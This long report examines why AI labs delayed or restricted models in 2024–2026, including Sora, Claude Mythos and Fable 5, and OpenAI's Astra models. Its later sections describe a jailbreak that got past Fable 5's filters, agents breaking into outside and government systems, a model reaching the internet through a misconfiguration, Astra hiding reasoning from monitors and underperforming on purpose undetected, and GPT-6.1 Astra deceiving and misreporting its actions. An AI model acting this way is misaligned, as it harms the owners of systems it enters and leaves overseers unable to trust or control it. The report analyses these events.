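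The released product reflected both concerns. OpenAI had built a faster version, Sora Turbo. TechCrunch (2024), citing The Information, reported that the original had taken more than ten minutes to make a one-minute clip. KrASIA reported that Turbo made four ten-second clips in 72 seconds at the launch. That is more than five times as much video per second of waiting, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how many chips each version used. OpenAI also launched Sora five weeks after the American election and let only a few testers upload pictures of people. The dates alone don't show whether cost or caution caused more of the delay.

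The clips in the February preview ran for up to a minute, but the released product limited videos to 20 seconds. Subscribers paying $20 a month could make up to 50 videos at low resolution, and those paying $200 got ten times as much use. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sora is here* (2024) that it was "still working to make the technology affordable for everyone". Even with these limits, OpenAI underestimated demand and had to pause new sign-ups, according to PCMag's *OpenAI Limits Sora Access After Higher-Than-Expected Demand*.

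In September 2025 OpenAI launched a separate Sora app, built around a new model, that let people put themselves into short videos. Altman said soon afterwards that the need for more computing was the "number-one lesson" of the launch, according to *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*. On 24 March 2026 the company announced that it would close Sora, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the date developers would lose access.

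OpenAI blamed a shortage of computing power. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told CNBC that the company had to make difficult choices and that "often we hold back models" (quoted in The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*). The Decoder thought Sora's falling popularity was probably the deciding factor, and also mentioned copyright problems and cheaper Chinese rivals. Tangermann, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that OpenAI wanted the chips for coding and business products built on its next model.

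These explanations fit together, because a lab facing a shortage has to choose which products to keep, and an unpopular one is easy to drop. It is unclear how much OpenAI saved, though PixelMind AI's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on Sora* repeats a report that Sora cost roughly $1 million a day to run.

### GPT-4o's image generator and the shortage of chips

OpenAI also took 316 days to release the image generator built into GPT-4o after first showing samples from it. It showed the samples when it announced the model on 13 May 2024, but still had no release date for a new image model that October. *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) announced the release on 25 March 2025.

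Demand then exceeded OpenAI's capacity. Altman said that free users would have to wait, BGR reported, and within days OpenAI had limited how many images people could make. "Our GPUs are melting," he wrote, as quoted in Nolan (2025), *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs*. On 31 March he said ChatGPT had added a million users in an hour, according to TechSpot (2025), and promised free users up to three images a day. Capacity clearly limited who could use the generator after its release. This is weaker evidence that capacity also delayed the release during the previous ten months, when OpenAI did not yet know how popular the generator would be.

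In August 2025, a week after OpenAI launched GPT-5, Altman told reporters that the company had better models but could not offer them "because we don't have the capacity" (Fortune, 2025). He did not name the models, though the Olympiad model from the month before would fit the description.

Altman had reasons to say this whether or not it was true. GPT-5's launch had gone badly, and he was making a case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. That December, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that demand for images had made it hard to launch other features and invest in research. Gizmodo thought this sounded like an excuse for falling behind Google. Outsiders can also suspect a lab of citing safety when the obstacle is cost, as some did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

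OpenAI's later conduct makes the shortage more believable. When it closed Sora, it lost Disney, a partner that had agreed to invest $1 billion, and it probably would not have given that up if the shortage were only an excuse. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that all the leading AI labs were short of processing power for both research and products.

Altman also told the reporters in August that OpenAI was "profitable on inference", meaning on answering users' requests (quoted in Willison, 2025). This is consistent with his complaint about capacity, because a lab can make money on every request and still run out of chips. If a better model needs ten times as much computing per answer, each answer takes the place of ten that the lab could have sold from the old model. The lab would have to charge at least ten times as much per answer to make the switch worthwhile,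 and most users wouldn't pay that.

### Smaller models, price tiers and usage limits

A lab can get a costly ability to the public sooner by making each answer cheaper. It can distil the model, train a smaller one, shorten the model's reasoning or reduce the number of attempts. In ARC Prize's April 2025 tests, o4-mini at its medium setting scored 42% on ARC-AGI-1, about the same as the larger o3's 41% at its low setting. On ARC-AGI-2, where both did badly, o4-mini cost $0.23 a puzzle and o3 cost $1.22.

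If the answers are still expensive, the lab can sell fewer of them by charging a high price, which reduces the number of users, and by limiting how much each user can ask for. In the earlier example, a lab that charged $250 a month for the six-attempt o3 preview could give each subscriber nine answers to hard questions a month, which would cost $243 at list prices. With 20,000 subscribers, the lab would have to produce 180,000 answers a month instead of 10 million, and would need less than 2% as many chips.

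OpenAI and Google used mixtures of these methods, and their customers saw the difference.

| First shown | First product | Release lag | What users received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora, 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 298 days | A faster version, with clips a third as long and a monthly limit |
| GPT-4o's image generator, 13 May 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 316 days | Images with temporary limits, and a longer wait for free users |
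| o3, 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 days | A different model with less computing per task |
| Google's Olympiad model, 21 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 11 days | A bronze-level version with a daily limit |

A short release lag can therefore be misleading. Google's 11 days and OpenAI's "several months" are not directly comparable, because Google released a bronze-level model and OpenAI was talking about gold-medal ability. Google's approach was still better for its customers, who got a useful product in August and a stronger one later.

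Running a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. According to a forum summary, *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen* (2024), OpenAI's cost of running models fell about tenfold in the year to October 2024, and DeepSeek's 12-cent gold medal suggests that costs kept falling into 2026. Labs have also been adding chips quickly. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's computing capacity and revenue have both roughly tripled each year.

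Demand has grown at least as fast, partly because people have begun to use agents, which work through long tasks and use far more tokens than a short chat. In mid-2026 Brockman said that there would not be enough computing in the world to meet all the demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. He put the number of people using agents at perhaps 10 to 20 million, compared with about a billion for ChatGPT. If a fifth of ChatGPT's users took up agents, agents would have 10 to 20 times as many users as he estimated. Even if OpenAI's capacity keeps tripling every year, it would take two to three years to grow by that much, unless each task comes to need less computing.

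## Claude Mythos and Claude Fable: a limited release for cyber defence, February to July 2026

Anthropic was also short of computing power in early 2026, but it said it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it feared what attackers would do with it. Anthropic first offered the model, through Project Glasswing, only to organisations that would use it to find and repair flaws. Nine weeks later it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with filters meant to keep it from helping attackers. Three days after that release, the US government restricted Fable 5, and the public could not use it for 19 days.

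| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic begins internal deployment of Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing | Eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anyone (Fable 5); vetted organisations (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models | No customers |
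| 26 June | The Commerce Department clears Mythos 5 for some users | More than 100 American companies and federal agencies |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Anyone (Fable 5); approved organisations (Mythos 5) |

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), many partners had already been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced the limited release on 7 April, so they probably got it within about a month of Anthropic's own staff. The public got access 105 days after the first internal use, though anyone who missed Fable 5's first three days had to wait until day 127.

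### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

All large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an attacker crash a machine or take control of it. Finding such a flaw and writing an exploit, code that takes advantage of it, used to require rare skill. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could do both by itself, for previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

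The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. It later extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

Anthropic's formal safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, didn't require the company to withhold Mythos Preview. The model's system card applies the policy to four dangers: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by a model that doesn't behave as its developers intended, and automated research fast enough to upset the balance of power. Hacking is not among them. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks were low, and that the risk from new weapons would stay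 low even if anyone could use the model. The policy also didn't set a test of hacking ability for the model to pass before release, so Anthropic could decide for itself when release was safe.

In April, Anthropic said it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had filters that could block their most dangerous outputs, and that it would first try new filters on a less risky Opus model. In the month before it released Fable 5, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem. These actions are consistent with misuse being its real concern.

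### Computing, distillation and publicity

Many people doubted that Anthropic limited the release only to prevent misuse. In May, Lee (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that sceptics suspected the company could not handle the extra demand. Anthropic has said that safety was its only motive.

Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by early April, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had not planned for such growth. The analyst Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* that any chips Anthropic used to serve Mythos would have to come from its existing models, whose users were already complaining that Claude had got worse. Subscribers would strain capacity most, because they pay a flat fee rather than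 per token.

Thompson also quoted a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had told investors its larger computing capacity gave it a key advantage over Anthropic. Kim, who read the memo behind that report, quotes its claim that "compute is now a product constraint" in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity in 2025 at 1.4 gigawatts and its own at 1.9. The memo is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the passages Kim quotes compare the two companies in general and don't mention Mythos. OpenAI was also making a case to its own investors for its heavy spending on data centres.

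After their free credits ran out, Glasswing participants would pay $25 per million tokens read by Mythos Preview and $125 per million written. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were both priced at $10 and $50, and Axios reported that Fable cost twice as much as Opus. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so the price of this level of ability fell by 60% in nine weeks. Either Anthropic had learned to serve it more cheaply, or the first price was high because supply was short.

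Anthropic was still short of computing capacity when it released Fable 5. It included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, planned to charge for use after that, and said it would restore the model to subscriptions when it had enough capacity. So the shortage led Anthropic to ration Fable 5, but didn't prevent its release. Anthropic could also have rationed Mythos Preview in April by selling it at full price to any business willing to pay. Instead it allowed only security work and gave away up to $100 million of use, enough to buy 800 billion output tokens at list prices. That would be an odd decision if capacity had been the only obstacle. Serving cost may still have affected the timing, because a company that expects to have a cheaper model soon has a reason to wait for it.

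Thompson thought that Anthropic also wanted to stop competitors from distilling the model. Anthropic had accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Preventing distillation was probably one of its reasons for the limited release, since a few dozen vetted organisations are much easier to monitor than the general public, and Fable 5 came with a filter against distillation. But Anthropic kept selling its Opus models to the public after it discovered the copying, which suggests that the risk of distillation alone would not have led it to withhold a model.

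The remaining suspicion is that Anthropic wanted publicity, as some researchers had said of OpenAI and GPT-2. Thompson called the company's approach "disaster-porn-as-marketing-tool" and likened it to crying wolf, though he noted that the wolf in the story eventually comes. He supported using Mythos to find flaws before attackers did, because a later model would be dangerous even if this one was not.

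How much Anthropic exaggerated depends on how large the jump in ability was. In its system card, Anthropic reported a striking leap over its earlier models, but Lee wrote in May that outside analysis had suggested the advance might be less alarming than Anthropic had made it sound. Anthropic also expected other models to gain similar abilities before long, so it could only hope to give defenders a head start. If Anthropic's account of the model is right, attackers had no easy substitute for it in April, unlike the people who wanted to make abusive pictures while Google withheld Imagen.

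Amodei has said that withholding Mythos hurt Anthropic commercially, which is plausible but also flatters the company. Concern about misuse explains more of what Anthropic did than the other motives, including why it restricted the release to security work and put effort into filters. The shortage of computing power and the fear of distillation made a small release more convenient, and Anthropic benefited from the publicity whether or not it sought it.

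### What defenders did with the head start

By Amodei's count, Mythos found 271 new flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser and thousands more in private companies' software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) used a broader measure, counting the flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed each month and that were rated high or critical in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In June, the organisations disclosed about 1,500 such flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

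The timing fits Project Glasswing, because an organisation that finds a flaw in March or April needs some weeks to check it, write a fix and publish both. However, the count doesn't show which tool found each flaw. Axios reported that OpenAI was also giving vetted security researchers unrestricted access to its own models, and some organisations may have searched harder after Anthropic's warning. Mythos is the most likely main cause of the spike, but probably not the only one.

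A disclosure doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Attackers can sometimes work out how to exploit a flaw from the published report or the patch, and AI makes this much faster. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known Windows flaw. A wave of disclosures therefore helps organisations that update quickly, but could put slower ones, such as small hospitals and local utilities, at greater risk once attackers have a comparable model.

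The limited release may have supported attacks as well as defence. The Center for AI Safety relayed a *Financial Times* report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, was using Mythos for cyberattacks. Anthropic had restricted its partners in Project Glasswing to defensive work, so if the report is right, the agency was using the model on different terms.

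### How filters made general release possible

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so Anthropic had to make Fable 5 safe enough for the public without removing the abilities that made it dangerous. It relied mainly on misuse filters, which it calls classifiers. These cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to distil the model. When a classifier detects a risky request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice.

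Security requests are hard to sort because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. Anthropic divided them into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
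| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing repairs, studying past attacks | Allow, with some false alarms |

Anthropic blocked many low-risk requests on purpose and called this a safety margin. The dangerous requests lie further inside the blocked area, so someone who tricks the classifier a little should usually get something nearly harmless. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

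Before the release, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past the safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole range of harmful abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks completely and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time. To help catch them, it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, which it said "carries real costs for us with customers".

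The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and most of those sessions were probably harmless. If the filters trigger in 4% of sessions and one session in a thousand is an attempted attack, then 39 of every 40 alarms will interrupt legitimate work, even if the filters catch every attack. The filters also affected some users much more than others. A biologist lost most of what was new about the model, because Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, while a novelist might never have noticed the filters.

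When Fable 5 launched in June, Dianne Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product, told Fortune (2026) that the filters would block some harmless requests at first, but that the company wanted to make the model generally available "in a safe manner as soon as we could". By 12 June, Anthropic had acknowledged that many users had complained about the filters. A precise filter takes longer to build than a crude one, so Anthropic could release Fable 5 in June only by blocking more harmless requests.

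Anthropic later eased some of these problems. In September it released Fable 5.1, whose filters raised fewer false alarms, and added privacy protections for business users, as Axios reported. In October it opened a programme with three levels of access, in which security professionals can apply for looser filters.

### Limits that users could not see

Anthropic also limited how much Fable 5 would help people develop advanced language models. It had promised to notify users whenever a request about security, biology, chemistry or distillation went to Opus 4.8, but at first it did not tell them when the limits on AI research applied. It disclosed these limits in the models' system cards, where developers soon found them. They objected that the model would become less helpful without their knowing, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research*.

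Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up AI development. Critics suspected that it did not want its own model to help its competitors. Both motives would lead to the same limits, and it was in the company's interest to cite the first. Neither requires secrecy, though secrecy makes a filter harder to get around because people can't tell which wording failed to get past it.

For researchers, a hidden limit is worse than a refusal. A researcher who is refused can use another model, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may conclude that their own idea doesn't work. Hidden limits also make users trust normal answers less, since they can't tell which ones have been weakened. Anthropic kept the limits after the backlash but agreed to make them visible, as the Center for AI Safety reported.

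### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June, a week before the release of Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. He had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, gives this account in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and calls the signed order a scaled-back version of the draft. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, considers the two nearly identical.

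The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". That release can come well before the public gets the model. The Center for AI Safety instead summarised the order as asking companies for new models 30 days before general release. The framework covers only models whose hacking ability passes a threshold in classified tests, as judged by the director of the NSA. The order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

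The exact wording affects how long people wait. If Anthropic had given the government Mythos Preview on 24 February, the day its own staff began using it widely, a full 30 days would have ended on 26 March. Anthropic could still have announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, but the partners who began several weeks earlier would have lost some of their head start. The public would not necessarily have waited longer for Fable 5. A lab that goes straight from internal use to general availability has no partner stage it can shorten, so a review could delay its launch by up to a month.

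None of this applied to Fable 5, because officials had until 1 August to design the framework. But Anthropic had worked with the US government to test the model's safeguards in the weeks before its release.

### Why the government restricted Fable 5

The government used a different power, export control, to stop Fable 5. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

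The concern came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and is one of the Glasswing partners. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its filters and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models on the same flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could also find them, and that every model tested could write the exploit, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5.

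If those tests are sound, the method gave attackers almost nothing they could not already get. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so others with access to the report could check the result. It argued that if labs had to recall a product over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop, because every lab's filters have such weaknesses.

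The Center for AI Safety saw more sense in the government's decision. Anthropic had judged the unfiltered model too dangerous for the public, so the safety of Fable 5 depended on its filters, and evidence that someone had bypassed them deserved a serious response. Officials also had to decide before they could know how broadly the method would work. A pause of a few days to find out would have been reasonable. But the government's concern about filters doesn't explain why it restricted Mythos 5, whose vetted users already worked without most of the security filters. The directive left the people repairing software without the strongest defensive tool for two weeks.

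Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The government's stated reason was national security, and nobody has produced evidence that politics played a part, though this history makes it reasonable to ask. Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that a clash was coming anyway, because some later model would be powerful enough to justify one. He added that cynics could fairly ask why a company that considered Mythos so dangerous had released Fable at all.

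Commerce Department officials cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders on 26 June, but Fortune (2026) noted that their letter did not mention Fable. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time. Government researchers tested the old and new filters and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also interrupted more harmless work in ordinary coding, which made the model slightly less useful to the public than before.

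Anthropic still wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence. In the meantime, it promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, before broad release. The executive order had left such access voluntary, but Anthropic now knew the government could use export controls to shut down a model within days of its launch. Bove points out that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Few investors would want to buy into a company that might lose its best product again without warning.

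## OpenAI's Astra models and the models kept inside labs, 2026

Anthropic held back Mythos mainly because of what attackers might do with it. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed a model called Astra partly for the same reason, but also because the model might do damage without being told to. By November both companies were using models internally that were not available to the public, and some employees doubted that the companies could ever release them safely.

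AI researchers call a model misaligned when it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. This matters more in agents than in chatbots. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may work for hours with passwords and an internet connection, and may break into an unrelated system to finish its task quickly. Filtering out dangerous requests does little to prevent this, since the request may be harmless. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) points out that the danger also exists during internal development, before any customer has access.

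Whether other labs have released similar models matters less here than it did with image generators. Withholding one image generator may prevent little harm, because a criminal can use another. But if a model tends to exceed its instructions, every company that runs it adds to the harm.

### How OpenAI delayed and then released GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, whereas Anthropic's policy had left Anthropic free to decide what to do about Mythos.

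OpenAI also had reason for caution because other OpenAI models had got into an outside company's systems during a test in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held its largest planned run for longer. It also began running model-written code in more isolated environments with less internet access. Many Astra experiments stayed on hold until staff had moved them there, and OpenAI gave priority to safety research.

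A new system monitors the models as they work. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing, to examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the system reports a likely serious breach and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to stop the work. The company estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. Even without any alarms, a lab with a fixed number of chips could then run only about 100 monitored experiments in the time it would otherwise take to run 120.

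OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra reached the critical level, and on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the delay, it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. Only businesses got it at first, so that they could fix flaws in their software, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days.

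OpenAI's case for releasing Astra relied heavily on tests of its behaviour. One test, modelled on the July incident, gave models very hard hacking exercises and left surrounding systems exposed as bait. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol.

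The overview also gives a reason to trust such tests less. Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to put anything incriminating there. When testers pushed Astra to do badly on purpose without alerting the monitors, it succeeded. Astra was doing what the testers wanted, and OpenAI found that it broke fewer rules than Sol overall. But a lab that bases release decisions on a model's behavior in tests needs tests that the model can't fool, and these are harder to design for Astra than for Sol.

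### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training again in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributed the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to reach the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, and fixed the flaws they found.

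Training resumed on 1 October, within a week of the announcement, but OpenAI didn't report this until 23 October. Outsiders can't see a training pause begin or end, so they depend on the lab for both dates.

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. According to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it reported what it had done.

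Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the new version had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. This is difficult because persistence is much of what customers want from an agent. An agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle will finish more work, but it may also try to get around limits on what it is permitted to do.

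OpenAI kept releasing other models. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company launched two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra also came out before the next Astra. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to paying ChatGPT users and developers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra on an unspecified day in October, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned for a better Astra.

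*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that some early testers complained that the new models got stuck in loops or stopped before finishing a task. Stopping early is roughly the opposite of the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, and correcting that fault may have contributed to the new one, though this is a guess. OpenAI believed that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements.

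OpenAI's stated reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is fairly believable because it is specific and unflattering, and because *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news before the company confirmed it. But OpenAI also had little to lose by waiting. It had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier, so it already had a new flagship to sell, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, when showing restraint could only help. Whatever the motive, most people who would have used GPT-6.1 Astra presumably kept using GPT-6 Astra, which had done better on both evaluations, so the delay probably reduced the risk.

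### How Anthropic's position changed

Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models became more capable than it could control. In February 2026 it weakened that commitment by revising its Responsible Scaling Policy to make any delay depend on its lead over rivals. Axios reported Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

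The argument has some force, because a lab that pauses while level with its competitors loses customers and influence, and the public gets the competitors' models anyway. But it assumes that the competitors are less careful, which every lab can believe about the others. If three labs are level and all follow this policy, none of them will ever pause.

In June, according to Axios, Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development in a post about self-improving models, but it would not pause alone. On 14 August, it said its most capable models required no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI described its own pause, and Axios remarked in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that the two companies had swapped their usual roles.

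By September, Anthropic's chief executive was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that labs had to improve their models more slowly, though he did not propose halting training. He said AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He also feared that a group of agents as misaligned as those in OpenAI's July incident, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to misbehave in ways worth studying. He argued that an extra year or two would now be useful because researchers could learn a great deal from current models.

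On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced steps Anthropic was taking on its own in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, though no incident had prompted the delay. It paused general release of new frontier models (its most advanced) until its misuse filters improved. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research aimed at making models more powerful.

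The release pause therefore concerns misuse, while the other two measures are mostly about the models themselves and how fast they improve. The 14-day wait is much longer than the 24-hour review Anthropic held before opening Mythos Preview to its staff in February, though the wait applies only to one kind of work. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in August that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not a fixed delay. By her test, the release pause is better designed than the 14-day wait because it ends when the filters are good enough rather than on a set date.

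Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. He has an interest in saying so, and outsiders can't easily judge how much the company loses from the training delay. Smaller experiments continue, chips that aren't training a new model can serve customers, and outside forecasters expected the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only days.

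### What each kind of delay does

People call all of these measures pauses, but their effects differ.

| What the lab delays | What its staff can do meanwhile | What the public waits for | Examples from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Use existing models and run smaller experiments | A model that doesn't exist yet | OpenAI's pauses in summer and September; Anthropic's six-week delay |
| Internal deployment | Test the new model, but not use it for some or all real work | A finished model, if the delay also holds up its release | OpenAI's alignment test before internal use of Astra; Anthropic's 14-day wait |
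| Release | Use the new model | A finished model | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra; Anthropic's pause on general release |

If a lab delays only a model's release, its staff can use that model to help build the next one, which widens the gap between the lab and everyone else. Delaying training narrows the gap, because the lab's best model stays the same while the lab prepares it for the public.

A lab that declines to sell a finished model that may misbehave protects users, but it has to delay internal deployment to protect itself. For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. When Jain explained the decision on GPT-6.1, she said OpenAI wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users".

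### What a lab gains from a model it does not sell

The largest gain is probably faster research, because staff can hand some of their work to agents that run on the unreleased model. Doubling the agents' success rate can much more than double the time saved, since staff have to check failures as well as successes. Suppose a researcher hands over ten three-hour tasks and spends half an hour checking each result. If the agents complete a quarter of the tasks, they save 7.5 hours of work, or 2.5 hours after subtracting the 5 hours of checking. If agents running on a better model complete half, they save 15 hours, or 10 hours after checking, which is four times as much. A model only somewhat better than the one on sale could therefore be much more useful inside the lab. Released models speed up research too, so not all of this gain comes from keeping a model unreleased.

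Research also competes with customers for chips. If a researcher used $2,000 of AI a day at list prices, that would come to $40,000 over a month of 20 working days, as much as 2,000 subscribers pay at $20 a month.

A lab can also publish results from a model it keeps private. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had used an unreleased research version of Claude, according to *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results. Mathematics suits this approach because others can check a proof without access to the model. The lab gets credit without paying to serve the model to the public or giving attackers a chance to misuse it.

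Keeping a model inside the lab also has the advantage of hiding it from competitors. They can't query it, so they can't distil it or measure what it does well and copy the approach. A lab gives up some of this secrecy when it publishes a striking result, a risk that made Anthropic careful about demonstrations in 2023.

### What AI researchers expected in 2025

Researchers had predicted much of this. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on 40- to 60-minute interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

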